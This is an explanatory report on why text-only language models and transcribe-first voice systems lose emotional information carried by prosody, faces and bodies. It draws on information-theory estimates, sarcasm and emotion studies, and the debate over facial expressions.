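# Why text-only language models may miss emotional cues from voice, face and body

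## What is a text-only model, and which emotional cues never reach it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of writing and uses them to produce or classify text. People talk to these models about their lives, and psychologists test the models' grasp of emotion, very often in writing alone. But people also show emotion through non-verbal cues, which are signs that come through voice, face, posture, gesture or timing rather than word choice. Whether a language model can understand emotion without these cues depends on what its input leaves out and how much of that a reader can reconstruct.

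*What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) uses "I really love this place!" as an example of ambiguity. One hotel guest might say it sincerely on the balcony, and another might say it sarcastically while looking down at a blocked shower drain. Anyone in the room could tell the two apart, but the transcript (the written words without the sound) is the same for both. Some sarcastic sentences depend less on the voice. Another of the paper's examples, "Wow, the dog smells amazing after rolling around in the garbage!", is clearly sarcastic even in writing, because readers know that garbage smells bad.

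Most of what separates the two hotel recordings is prosody, which means how something is said: its pitch, loudness, tempo, pauses and voice quality, such as breathiness or a creak. Yadavalli and colleagues leave open whether laughter counts as prosody, but a bare transcript omits it either way. Face, posture and gaze are missing even before transcription, because a sound recording doesn't capture them. By the same researchers' measurements, the loss of emotional information is large.

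Writers can use commas, question marks, italics and emoji to restore some of what a voice conveys. "You're leaving already?" has the word order of a statement, and in writing only the question mark makes it a question. When Yadavalli and colleagues trained programs to spot questions, they first deleted full stops, commas and question marks because the punctuation would have revealed the answer.

A novelist can go further and describe the voice or the face, as in "her voice went flat and she looked at the floor," which gives readers cues they still have to interpret. "She said bitterly" gives them the narrator's conclusion instead, so a model that answers "bitter" has only read the word.

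### Three meanings of "text-only"

"Text-only" can describe how developers trained a model, what input a user gives it, or how researchers set up an experiment, so a claim that is true in one sense can easily be false in another.

A text-only model is trained without pictures or sounds, so anything it learns about voices and faces comes from what people have written about them. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, is one example. Yadavalli and colleagues trained it further on transcripts from television and podcasts to see how much the words alone reveal about sarcasm and emotion.

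A model that is given only text may have been trained on much more than text. For example, anyone who sends only a typed message to a model that also accepts photographs is using it as a text-only model.

A text-only experiment gives a model only written material, even if the model can accept other inputs. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment, in which nine models took FACET, a test of 480 expert-written items, each in English and Chinese. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could also accept audio, images and video, according to the November 2025 version of Google's *Gemini models*, but the test gave it only text. Its score therefore shows how well it handles written scenarios and leaves open how it would do with a recording. A high score also couldn't prove that reading is enough to learn about emotion,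 because the model may owe part of its competence to pictures and sound.

### What the leading models accept

In late 2026, few flagship models are text-only in the training sense, because most accept images. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Models* lists all of the company's latest general models as accepting text and images. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for its September flagship, lists audio and video as "Not supported". The same is true of the 17 November successor, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a third-party listing. OpenAI sells separate models for sound. One of them, described in OpenAI's *gpt-audio*, accepts audio but not images or video, so a developer who combines it with Astra sends the voice to one model and a still picture of the face to the other.

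Every current Claude model likewise takes text and images and answers in text, according to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*. A photograph can show an expression, but not how quickly it came or went. Anthropic (2026) describes the inputs of Claude Opus 5.5 as "text (including voice dictation) and image inputs", so a user may speak to Claude, but the dictation counts as text.

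Google's general models, by contrast, accept more than text. Gemini 3 Pro takes text, images, video, audio and PDF files, according to the February 2026 version of Google's *Gemini models*. Google has since released newer flagships, most recently the one Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. It also offers a separate model, Gemini 3.8 Live, for live conversation.

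Models trained only on text are now mostly older or smaller ones. But capable models still commonly receive only text. When users don't notice this, the most common reason is that they are using a voice system that passes the model only text.

### Voice systems that transcribe first

A person can talk aloud to a model that has no audio input. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes a "chained voice pipeline", in which a speech-recognition program turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. OpenAI's sample code uses GPT-6.2 Astra as the language model. If the guest with the blocked drain rings such a system and says "I really love this place", the model receives those five words without her tone of voice, and it may reply, through a warm synthetic voice, that it is delighted to hear it.

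The sound does get as far as the recogniser. Whisper, an OpenAI speech-recognition model whose training took in 680,000 hours of audio, has two halves: an encoder, which converts a chart of the sound's frequencies over time into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which converts those numbers into words. Yadavalli and colleagues took the encoder alone, put a classifier on top, trained it further, and had a program that judges sarcasm and emotion from the recording. In an ordinary transcription system all of that goes missing at the point where the words come out. (The further training changed the encoder, so the experiment doesn't prove that Whisper registers sarcasm as it comes out of the box.)

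Developers still have decent reasons to build the chain. They can store the transcript, check it against company policy before the model replies, hold back speech until the system has an approved answer, and replace any one part without changing the others. OpenAI's *Audio and voice* presents this as the route for a company that wants to add a voice to its existing text agent.

One alternative is OpenAI's Realtime API, in which a single model interprets the audio, decides what to do and speaks. Another is GPT-Live, which OpenAI recommends for new conversational applications. Its live model listens and speaks at the same time, and delegates reasoning and the use of tools to a separate backend, for which a company can keep its existing text workflow. The caller's tone certainly reaches the live model, but it may not reach the model that works out what to do about her complaint. That depends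 on what the live model or the application passes along. OpenAI advises developers to test their voice agents on accents, background noise, names, numbers, interruptions and delays, but does not list whether the agent caught the caller's mood.

### Tokens, hidden states, probes and steering

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Sound can also be turned into tokens. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them using the surrounding text. A hidden state is the list that the model computes at a given layer for a given piece of input. The word "place" has a different hidden state after "I really love this" than after "put him in his", because the calculation includes the context.

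The same tokens produce the same hidden states in a text-only model. If the sincere and sarcastic recordings have the same transcript and the same preceding text, no analysis of those states can show which guest was speaking. Only earlier text can help tell them apart. If someone mentioned the drain two sentences earlier, sarcasm becomes the better guess, and Yadavalli and colleagues cite earlier work in which the preceding lines of dialogue improved sarcasm detection.

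Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier or projection, to test whether some property can be read from a model's hidden states. To build a probe for anger, they run a few hundred angry and calm passages through the model, record the hidden state *h* for each, and find a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the score *w · h + b* high for the angry passages and low for the calm ones. They judge the probe by how well it works on passages that weren't used to fit it. Researchers don't change the model when they fit a probe, whereas in the sarcasm and emotion programs above they also adjusted the language model or the speech encoder.

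A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers use steering. They first find an emotion vector, a direction in the hidden states associated with one emotion concept. One simple way is to average the hidden states over many passages about anger and subtract the average over passages about other things. They then add this vector *v* to the hidden states *h* as the model runs, giving *h + αv*, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they increase the strength *α*. If its replies grow angrier, the direction has some influence on what the model writes.

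All of this requires access to the model's inner numbers, which outsiders have only with open models. Even then, the possible experiments depend on the variant. Google says that every variant of its open Gemma 4 family accepts text and images, but only E2B and E4B accept audio. Someone probing another variant can give it a written description of a trembling voice but not a recording of one.

### Four abilities under one word

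"Understanding an emotion" can mean at least four things. For irritation, the first is having the concept, which includes knowing that irritation is milder than rage, tends to follow a repeated nuisance, and makes a sharp reply more likely. The second is knowing its cues, for instance that irritated people may clip their words or sigh. The third is detecting those cues in a signal, such as by hearing a speaker clip her words in a recording. The fourth is feeling irritated.

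A person can know about an emotional cue without being able to detect it. A music critic who has gone deaf still knows what a strained voice is like but can no longer pick one out. A model trained only on text could in principle have the concept of an emotion and know its cues, since people write about both at length. But detecting a cue requires the signal itself, and no amount of reading will supply a particular caller's sigh. Whether such a model could feel emotion is a separate dispute, and many theories hold that feeling partly consists in perceiving one's own bodily state.

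Published tests don't always make these same distinctions. Lv and colleagues divide emotional intelligence into perception, cognition and interaction, but "perception" in FACET means naming the emotion in a written scenario. In this report's terms, that task requires concepts and knowledge about cues, but the model doesn't detect anything in a voice or a face. The researchers leave out feeling because they assume language models have no subjective experience, and they score only the models' observable behavior.

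Even in this text-only test, a model could do well on one task and poorly on another. GPT-5 came second of the nine models on the questions with a right answer, in both languages. But in pairwise comparisons of the models' replies to emotional conversations, it came last in Chinese and eighth in English. Every model also did worse on emotions that a character was hiding than on apparent ones. The best English score was about 60% for apparent emotions and 38% for hidden ones. Missing sound alone can't explain that weakness, because the questions never included sound.

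### Who decides what the right answer is?

A score like 38% depends on a reference label, the answer an emotion test counts as correct. The label can be the emotion the person reports, the one observers judge them to have, or the one an actor was told to show.

Suppose a director asks an actor to say "I really love this place!" with contempt. The actor mostly feels nervous, and seven of the ten people who watch the clip choose "amused". The correct label is contempt if researchers use the director's instruction, nervousness if they use the actor's own report, and amusement if they use the observers' judgement. A model that answers "amused" is marked correct only in the last case. None of the three labels is simply the truth about the clip, because people misreport their feelings, observers can agree with each other and be wrong about the speaker, and an instruction specifies only what the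 actor was trying to convey.

Real datasets mix these up in ways that are easy to overlook. For sarcasm, Yadavalli and colleagues used clips of 690 lines from television comedies, half of them sarcastic. Annotators marked the lines, so the labels are observers' judgements of actors following a script. For emotion, the researchers used podcast recordings in which each utterance has exactly one of ten labels, although they acknowledge that a speaker may convey several emotions at once.

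In a written scenario, there is no real person to observe or question, so the test-writers decide which emotion is correct. In one FACET item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without giving specifics, and the junior colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most of the models labelled the reply as grievance. Lv and colleagues count this as an error because the test's label is aversion or dissatisfaction, and they think it shows a tendency to mistake restrained resistance for passive hurt. They may well be right about the tendency, but in a real office an observer would have judged by the colleague's tone and could have asked them afterwards.

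## How much information about emotion is lost when speech is written down?

For decades, psychologists have measured what listeners can pick up from tone of voice, usually by recording people saying the same sentence in several emotional tones.

### What anger, fear, sadness and joy sound like

Much of this work goes back to *Acoustic profiles in vocal emotion expression* (Banse and Scherer, 1996), which measured 29 features of the voice across 14 emotions. The speakers used invented sentences that sounded like language but meant nothing, so listeners could judge emotion only from the voice. Four of the 16 most useful features described fundamental frequency, which is how fast the vocal folds vibrate and is heard as pitch. The rest described speed, loudness and above all timbre, the quality that makes one voice sound bright and another thin at the same pitch.

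Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell (2024) summarize the results in *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*. In hot anger and panic, the voice was high and its pitch moved little; in hot anger it was also bright. Elation raised the pitch too, but with more rise and fall. Sad voices were quiet and thin. Milder versions of an emotion could sound quite different from the extreme. Anxious speakers, for instance, were quiet and kept to the middle of their pitch range, so the word "fear" covers two rather different voices. The measurements gave no equally clear profile for ordinary happiness or cold anger.

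A high voice could therefore mean rage, terror or delight, and a quiet one could mean sadness, anxiety, shame or boredom. Listeners can generally hear how worked up someone is more easily than whether they are pleased, but Banse and Scherer found that the voice carries some information about both. Their statistical procedure, which sorted the recordings by the measurements alone, confused much the same emotions as human listeners did, which suggests that the listeners' mistakes came from real similarities in sound.

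Some of these patterns have physical causes. Juslin and Laukka (2003) write in *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance* that anger tightens the muscles of the larynx and raises the air pressure below the vocal folds, which changes the timbre of the voice. They distinguish such "push" effects from "pull" effects, in which speakers adjust their voices to suit social norms or to influence someone. Both effects shape the voice of a receptionist who is furious with a caller but has to sound pleasant.

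Juslin and Laukka reviewed 104 studies of the voice. They scored listeners on an index where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, regardless of how many answers a study offered. A score of 0.89 roughly means picking the right emotion out of five 70% of the time. Listeners from the speaker's own culture did best with anger and sadness (0.93 each), followed by fear (0.88) and happiness (0.87). The overall score was 0.90 when speaker and listener shared a culture and 0.84 when they did not. Listeners often confused sadness with tenderness, but seldom with happiness.

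Everyday speech is probably harder. In most of these studies the speakers portrayed an emotion on request, and Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues warn that such portrayals may lean on stereotypes. Researchers also often throw out recordings that a first group of judges fails to recognise, which leaves the clearest ones. (Selection can't explain everything, because Juslin and Laukka found similar accuracy in an earlier experiment of their own that skipped this step.)

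The profiles also vary from one set of recordings to another. In an analysis of 3,000 minutes of emotional speech from around the world, the link between sound and emotion varied with the speaker's country and language. People tend to sound lower when they act sad than when they act happy, but nobody has established how much lower a voice must be before it sounds sad. After nearly three decades of research, Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues call the idea of an acoustic signature for every emotion "illusory", even though people seem to read feelings from voices easily.

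### Entropy and mutual information

Experiments with a fixed sentence show that the voice matters, but they can't show how much it adds to ordinary speech, where the words may already convey the emotion. To measure that, researchers need a common unit for the information in the words and in the sound.

Information theory supplies one, the bit. Entropy measures how uncertain something is before anyone has looked at the evidence. If *Y* is the label on a clip and *p(y)* is the share of clips with label *y*, the entropy is

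*H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)*.

Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss, and ten have 3.3 bits. If 95% of the clips are sincere and 5% sarcastic, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, because "sincere" is nearly always the right guess.

The conditional entropy *H(Y | X)* is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once someone has seen *X*, which might be a transcript or a recording. Mutual information is the reduction:

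*I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)*.

Suppose half of the hotel guests who say "I really love this place!" mean it and half are being sarcastic. The transcript is the same either way, so a reader still has one full bit of uncertainty about whether a guest is sarcastic. If a listener who hears the voice is 90% sure each time, and is right 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the voice has supplied 0.53 bits.

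Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, used mutual information to estimate how much information words and prosody share. A transcript loses nothing when it drops emphasis that a reader could predict from the words. But the estimate doesn't show whether the rest of the prosody conveys the speaker's mood or only the structure of the sentence, which is the subject of *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026).

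Yadavalli and colleagues therefore estimated how many bits of information a recording carries about a label such as "sarcastic", and subtracted the number its transcript carries. Anyone with the recording can in principle write down the words, so the recording contains everything the transcript does. The difference is the information about the label that is in the sound but not the words.

The researchers attribute that difference to prosody because they consider the rest of the sound, such as background noise and the speaker's identity, mostly irrelevant. This is a reasonable approximation for podcasts but a weaker one for television comedies, where some characters are sarcastic far more often than others. A program could do well at detecting sarcasm by recognising those characters' voices, without detecting anything in their tone.

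### What the recordings added

Yadavalli and colleagues used the predictions of trained programs to estimate how much uncertainty about sarcasm remains after hearing a recording, since the true value is unknown. For each test clip, a program assigns a probability to every possible label, and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct one. A probability of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.32 bits, 0.5 gives 1 bit, and 0.2 gives 2.32 bits. The average penalty over the test clips is the estimate of *H(Y | X)*.

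They used four sizes of GPT-2 for the transcripts. For the recordings, they used the encoders from four sizes of Whisper, as well as wav2vec 2.0, which is initially trained only on sound. They tried 20 combinations of training settings for each size and kept the run with the lowest loss. Because the sarcasm set is so small, they divided it into five parts and tested on each in turn. For the question task, they took about 19,000 podcast sentences, roughly half of them questions, and matched the lengths of the two groups so that the models could not use duration to identify questions.

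The table gives the results in bits. The paper states the differences and approximate ratios, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Label | Uncertainty at the start | Transcript | Recording | Added by the sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic or not | 1 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| One of ten emotions | 2.3 to 2.6 | at most 0.05 | about 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Question or not | about 1 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

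The recording carried more than ten times as much information about sarcasm and emotion as the transcript did. It carried only 2.4 times as much about whether someone was asking a question, because English word order often shows this. "Are you coming?" is recognisably a question even without its question mark.

The sound added more bits of information about emotion than about sarcasm, but the emotion task also started with more uncertainty because it had ten labels. The recordings removed almost the same share of each task's starting uncertainty, 20% for emotion and 22% for sarcasm, so about four-fifths remained after the programs had processed them. Seeing the speaker's face or knowing the earlier conversation might remove some of the rest, and a better program might find more information in the recording itself. Some of the uncertainty may also come from debatable labels.

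### Nothing computed from the transcript can restore the loss

It is tempting to think that a clever enough model could work its way back from the transcript to the speaker's tone. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, limits how far that can go. Let *Y* be the speaker's emotion, *T* the transcript, and *Z* anything that a computer works out from *T* alone, such as a hidden state, a summary or a chatbot's guess. Then

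*I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; T)*.

The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that *T* and *Z* together carry about *Y*:

*I(Y; T) + I(Y; Z | T) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; T | Z)*.

The computer worked only from the transcript, so *Z* adds nothing about the speaker for someone who already has the transcript, and *I(Y; Z | T)* is zero. The last term, *I(Y; T | Z)*, can't be negative, so *I(Y; Z)* can't exceed *I(Y; T)*.

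In a voice system that transcribes speech first, the theorem applies to every step after transcription. A larger language model, or a prompt to consider the caller's mood, may make better use of the words, but neither can recover information that was only in the sound. Any stage direction that a program adds to the finished transcript, such as "(sarcastically)", is also a guess from the words. A speech recogniser that adds one while it still has the audio is putting new information into the transcript.

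*I(Y; T)* already counts everything that an ideal reader could infer from the words, including that garbage smells bad, so general knowledge can't take a model past the theorem's limit. A real model can at best match that reader. More evidence about this particular speaker, such as the previous ten minutes of the call, would help, and the longer text would then replace *T* in the formula.

Another theorem, Fano's inequality, turns bits into a limit on accuracy. If there are *K* possible labels and a program is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, then

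*h(e) + e log₂(K − 1) ≥ H(Y | X)*,

where *h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)* is the entropy of a coin that comes up heads a fraction *e* of the time. With two labels the middle term is zero. A program that makes few mistakes is therefore possible only if little uncertainty remains.

The sarcasm set is easy to work out because half its lines are sarcastic, so the starting entropy is exactly 1 bit. If the transcript supplies 0.02 bits, 0.98 remain. An error rate of 42% gives *h(e)* = 0.98, so no program using only the transcript could be right more than about 58% of the time. If the recording supplies 0.22 bits, 0.78 remain, which gives an error rate of 23% and a limit of about 77%. Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. The 0.02 is the difference between two rounded numbers, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03, which would put the limit for transcripts between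 56% and 60%.

The inequality can also be used to calculate the minimum number of bits needed for a given accuracy. Listeners who pick the right emotion out of five equally common ones 70% of the time must be getting at least 0.8 bits from the voice. Yadavalli and colleagues' programs got only half a bit from podcasts, even though the podcast task had twice as many labels. Actors who exaggerate probably account for part of the gap, and people may also pick up more emotion from speech than the programs did.

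### Why 58% is not a true ceiling

The limits of 58% and 77% are tentative because they rest on estimates of 0.02 and 0.22 bits from particular models. A model's average loss can't fall below the true conditional entropy, except by luck on a finite test, so a poor model overestimates the remaining uncertainty and underestimates the information. These estimates are therefore lower bounds on the information in the transcript and the recording, and a stronger model could find more in either.

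There are good reasons to suspect that the transcripts contain more. Each sarcasm program had at most 552 lines to learn from. For emotion and questions, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights in GPT-2 to save time, whereas they retrained the audio encoders in full. Larger versions of GPT-2 mostly did little better than small ones, which is some evidence that size alone wouldn't help much. But even the largest is a model from 2019, and Yadavalli and colleagues accept that a more powerful one could raise the estimate. (A current model might also do well for the wrong reason, by having read the scripts of the comedies.)

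The information in the recordings is probably underestimated too. The researchers also trained programs on both the sound and the words, and these did worse than the better Whisper programs. Adding the words can't have removed information, so the shortfall must come from the programs or their training.

However, the researchers picked the best of their many runs by its result on the test clips themselves, which favours lucky runs and makes the amount of information look larger than it is. With only 690 clips of sarcasm, that could matter for a figure as small as 0.02.

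Better models could raise both estimates, so the 0.20 bits credited to the voice could shrink if they extracted more information from the words, or grow if they extracted more from the sound. Still, the text estimate for sarcasm would have to increase about elevenfold to match the current audio estimate, so only a very large error would reverse the ranking.

The accuracies in the paper show the same ranking. The audio-only programs were more accurate than the text-only ones at all three tasks, and the best sarcasm program beat the baseline published with the dataset by ten points. By Fano's inequality, a program that scored above 58% from transcripts alone would show that the figure of 0.02 bits is too low. For example, a program that got 65% of a large balanced test right would show that the transcripts carry at least 0.07 bits.

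Accuracy and information measured in bits can also diverge, because overconfidence raises the average log loss. A program that gives its answer a probability of 80% every time but is right 58% of the time has an average loss of 1.16 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit it would get by answering "fifty-fifty" throughout. By this method the program appears to have no information, although its accuracy is exactly at the supposed limit.

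The paper's biggest caveat is that every item is a single sentence, without the conversation before it. Yadavalli and colleagues expect that this context would make text much more informative about sarcasm and emotion, but would perhaps add much less to what the voice reveals, since earlier work found that the information only prosody carries is mostly local. Their estimates are therefore most relevant to a short text message or the opening of a customer-service call. They can't be applied directly to someone's written account of a bad week, and readers can infer a surprising amount from long transcripts.

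The researchers conclude that the text of one sentence is often not enough to judge sarcasm or emotion, whereas its prosody often is. Their conclusion about text is fair, but they seem to overstate how much prosody reveals, since about 80% of the uncertainty remained.

The number of bits also depends on how common sarcasm is, and it is much rarer in real conversation than in the test set. If one sentence in twenty were sarcastic, at most 0.29 bits per sentence could be lost. A program that always answered "sincere" would then be right 95% of the time, but it would learn nothing about any speaker and would miss every caller who said "Great, thanks" and meant the opposite.

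### Sarcasm by e-mail and by voice

GPT-2 may be a weak reader, so human performance with text alone is a useful comparison. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments on how well people convey tone in writing and how well they think they do. In one, 30 pairs of university students sent statements from a list, half of them sarcastic and half serious, either by e-mail or as recorded voice messages. Recipients judged the tone correctly 73% of the time by voice and 56% by e-mail, according to a summary by Mark Vickers for the American Management Association. The researchers considered the e-mail result no better than chance.

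These scores are just below the limits of 77% and 58% that follow from the sarcasm estimates. By Fano's inequality, the scores imply that the voice gave the students at least 0.16 bits of information about sarcasm and the e-mail at least 0.01. The close match with the limits is partly a coincidence, since the students' statements were not lines from television comedies. But the match still makes it less likely that GPT-2's poor result came only from the model's own limitations, because university students know far more about sarcasm than such a small model and still did hardly better than chance from the words alone.

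The result depends on the statements used. The e-mail readers would have understood the line about the dog and the garbage without help. So 56% isn't a reliable estimate of how often people understand sarcasm in e-mail generally, especially between friends who know each other's habits.

Across the experiments, senders also tended to overestimate how well they communicated over e-mail. Kruger and colleagues attribute this to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view. A sender who means a sentence sarcastically "hears" it that way while typing and forgets that the recipient won't. Someone typing to a chatbot could easily make the same mistake, though these experiments involved only human recipients.

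### How far do punctuation and emoji make up the loss?

Yadavalli and colleagues suggest that punctuation and emoji recover much of what writing loses. They cite a 2020 study by Holtgraves and Robinson, which found that emoji can help readers recognise indirect meaning. But they did not measure the recovery themselves. A researcher could use their method to do so by training one program on messages with emoji and another on the same messages without them, then comparing the results in bits.

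In the question task, the words without punctuation carried about 0.27 of the 1 bit needed to tell whether a sentence was a question. The question marks would have supplied the rest, because the researchers had used them to decide which sentences were questions. This isn't a fair test of punctuation in everyday writing, but it shows that text can easily carry this kind of information, even in a single character. If writers had one agreed mark for sarcasm and always used it, readers could detect sarcasm without hearing the voice.

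No such mark is in general use, and the marks people do use are ambiguous. A smiling face after "I really love this place" may mean that the guest is happy or that she is joking about the drain. An exclamation mark shows intensity, but it can express either delight or rage, which are also hard to tell apart by pitch.

Emoji are also deliberate, whereas a voice may reveal fear that the speaker is trying to hide. In Juslin and Laukka's terms, emoji have the pull effects of speech (deliberate expression) but not the push effects (the effects of involuntary bodily changes, such as a tightened larynx). If senders already hear the right tone in their own heads, as Kruger and colleagues found, they may see no reason to add an emoji to the messages that most need one.

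When a system transcribes a call, the speech recogniser chooses the punctuation, and the caller cannot add anything to the text. The recogniser can put a question mark after "You're leaving already" if it detects the rising pitch, but ordinary spelling has no mark for a shaking voice.

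## What do faces and bodies convey that words do not?

A recording of a call would preserve the caller's shaking voice, but not their face or posture. To study what face and posture add, psychologists need a way to describe a movement without first deciding what it means.

### Coding a face as action units

The Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, divides visible facial movements into numbered action units. Each unit is a movement made by one muscle or a small group of muscles. Unit 4 lowers the brows, unit 6 raises the cheeks and wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes, and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Someone coding a broad smile writes "6 + 12" rather than "happy", because the codes describe only the movement.

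Coders train for many weeks and then work through video frame by frame. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that experts' agreement on individual units approaches 0.80. Two coders of athletes' photographs did about as well in *Compositionality in the language of emotion*, with a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Trained people largely agree about which parts of a face have moved, but they disagree about what emotion the movements express.

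The table lists the combinations that researchers have proposed for six emotions. The last column comes from an early test by Ekman, who read short stories to Fore people in Papua New Guinea and filmed them showing the face they would make in each situation. Thirty-four American students watched videos of nine of these people and chose from six emotion words.

| Emotion | Proposed action units | Visible movement | Students who chose the intended emotion |
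|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 6 + 12 | Cheeks and lip corners up | 73% |
| Sadness | 1 + 4 + 15, with 11 or 17 | Inner brows raised and drawn together, lip corners down | 68% |
| Anger | 4 + 5 + 7 + 23 | Brows down, upper lids up, lids and lips tight | 51% |
| Disgust | 10 | Upper lip up | 46% |
| Surprise | 1 + 2 + 5 + 26 | Brows and upper lids up, jaw dropped | 27% |
| Fear | 1 + 2 + 5, or 5 + 20 | Brows and upper lids up, or upper lids up and lips stretched | 18% |

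The students did no better than chance on surprise and fear, perhaps partly because the facial expressions proposed for the two emotions share three action units.

### Does a scowl mean anger?

Ekman held that each of a small number of emotions has a typical facial expression that people everywhere share. He and others who hold this view attribute exceptions, such as an angry person smiling, to display rules (social norms about what to show), deliberate suppression or local custom. They think the typical expression still exists underneath.

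A fair amount of evidence supports his view. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* cites a comparison across 27 countries in which people largely agreed on which face matched each of the six emotions. *Female athletes explicitly gesture in emotional situations* describes studies of Olympic and Paralympic judo fighters, in which blind and sighted athletes moved their faces and bodies in similar ways after winning or losing. This similarity is hard to explain if people learn these movements only by watching others.

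Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found the link between facial expressions and emotions much looser. They separate two probabilities that are easy to confuse: how often an angry person scowls, *p*(scowl | anger), and how often a scowling person is angry, *p*(anger | scowl). A viewer needs the second to judge whether a scowling person is angry.

Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, and the figure did not exceed 35% for any of the six emotions. The correlation between the intensity of the face and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31, so either one accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. Barrett and colleagues call this weak. They count 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as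 weak, using cut-offs that come partly from Ekman and Dacher Keltner, who both defend the link between faces and emotions.

The review also covers two studies of judo winners, with less clear results. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other smiled with both facial action units 6 and 12, the combination many researchers have taken as the sign of real happiness. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone at the time. Facing an audience predicted this smile better than how happy the winner said he was.

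The second probability depends on how often people scowl when they aren't angry, and most studies don't report it. A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose someone is angry 10% of the time and scowls in 22% of the angry moments. If she also scowls in 5% of the other moments, because she is concentrating or confused, then

*p*(anger | scowl) = (0.22 × 0.10) / (0.22 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.33.

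Suppose a woman is angry 10% of the time and scowls in about 22% of her angry moments and 5% of the others. A viewer who took every scowl for anger would be wrong about two times in three. If she scowled in only 1% of the other moments, the chance that a scowl meant anger would rise to 71%. In either case, the viewer would learn very little from the absence of a scowl. At the 5% rate, it would lower the chance that she is angry from 10% to about 8%.

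The results of experiments on how people judge faces also depend on the method. In 83 of the 87 such studies in a 2002 meta-analysis, people only matched faces with words from a short list. People can do well at this by elimination, without knowing what the face means. Barrett and colleagues describe agreement as "moderate to strong" when people choose from a list, but "weak to moderate" when they choose their own words. Even with a list, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea did not label Ekman's photographs of the Fore as he had. They also read the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception.

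### What defenders of the link say

Keltner and Alan Cowen are among the best-known defenders of emotional expressions, but they don't claim that a scowl always means anger. Keltner and a co-author wrote in 2017 that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. In a 2019 review, Keltner, Cowen and two colleagues proposed "upwards of 20 multimodal expressions", many of which involve more than the face. The expression they describe for embarrassment includes narrowed eyelids, a controlled smile, a head turned down and away, and a hand touching the face. If they are right, a test limited to six facial configurations will miss much of what people show.

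Barrett and colleagues reply that hardly anyone has measured the spontaneous movements that go with these further emotions. One study covered 22 emotions with students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States, but the students were posing. Posed faces match the predicted expressions much more closely than the faces of people feeling the emotion, so they may mainly show what people believe an expression looks like. Even professional actors working from detailed scenarios varied a good deal. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) had moderately consistent and distinctive faces.

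*Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis, found that the more strongly players felt about a point, the more likely they were to show it, according to both their own ratings and those of outside coders. This is good evidence that people show their feelings, but not that each feeling has a distinct facial expression.

Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, describe another possibility, in which single movements result from appraisals, or evaluations of what an event means for one's goals and well-being. Observers would then infer the appraisals first and the emotion afterwards. This could explain why people lower their brows both when angry and when stuck on a crossword, since both involve an obstacle.

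Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, describe the debate as still open. Both sides accept that facial expressions vary and carry some information about emotion, but they disagree about whether the variations share a common core. Reading a particular face is about equally hard whichever side is right.

### Bodies after a win or a loss

In 2012 Hillel Aviezer and colleagues published a study of athletes' reactions to intense wins and losses. Viewers who saw only the faces rated both winners and losers as feeling something negative. The body was a more reliable guide to whether the emotion was positive or negative, and Aviezer and colleagues concluded that the face is ambiguous, according to *The Body as Evidence for the Nature of Language*.

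The body can change how people read a facial expression. Wang, Xia and Zhang (2017), in *Face-body integration of intense emotional expressions of victory and defeat*, combined the faces and bodies of professional players into matching and mismatched pairs. People recognised the facial expression better when the body matched it.

A later experiment found that the faces convey slightly more than the ratings suggest. *Can Perceivers Differentiate Intense Facial Expressions?* reports that viewers who had to choose between positive and negative were right about 63% of the time for losing tennis players and 62% for winning ones, compared with 50% for guessing. They looked more at the eyes of the losers and more at the mouths of the winners. People seem to miss this small difference when they rate faces without having to choose.

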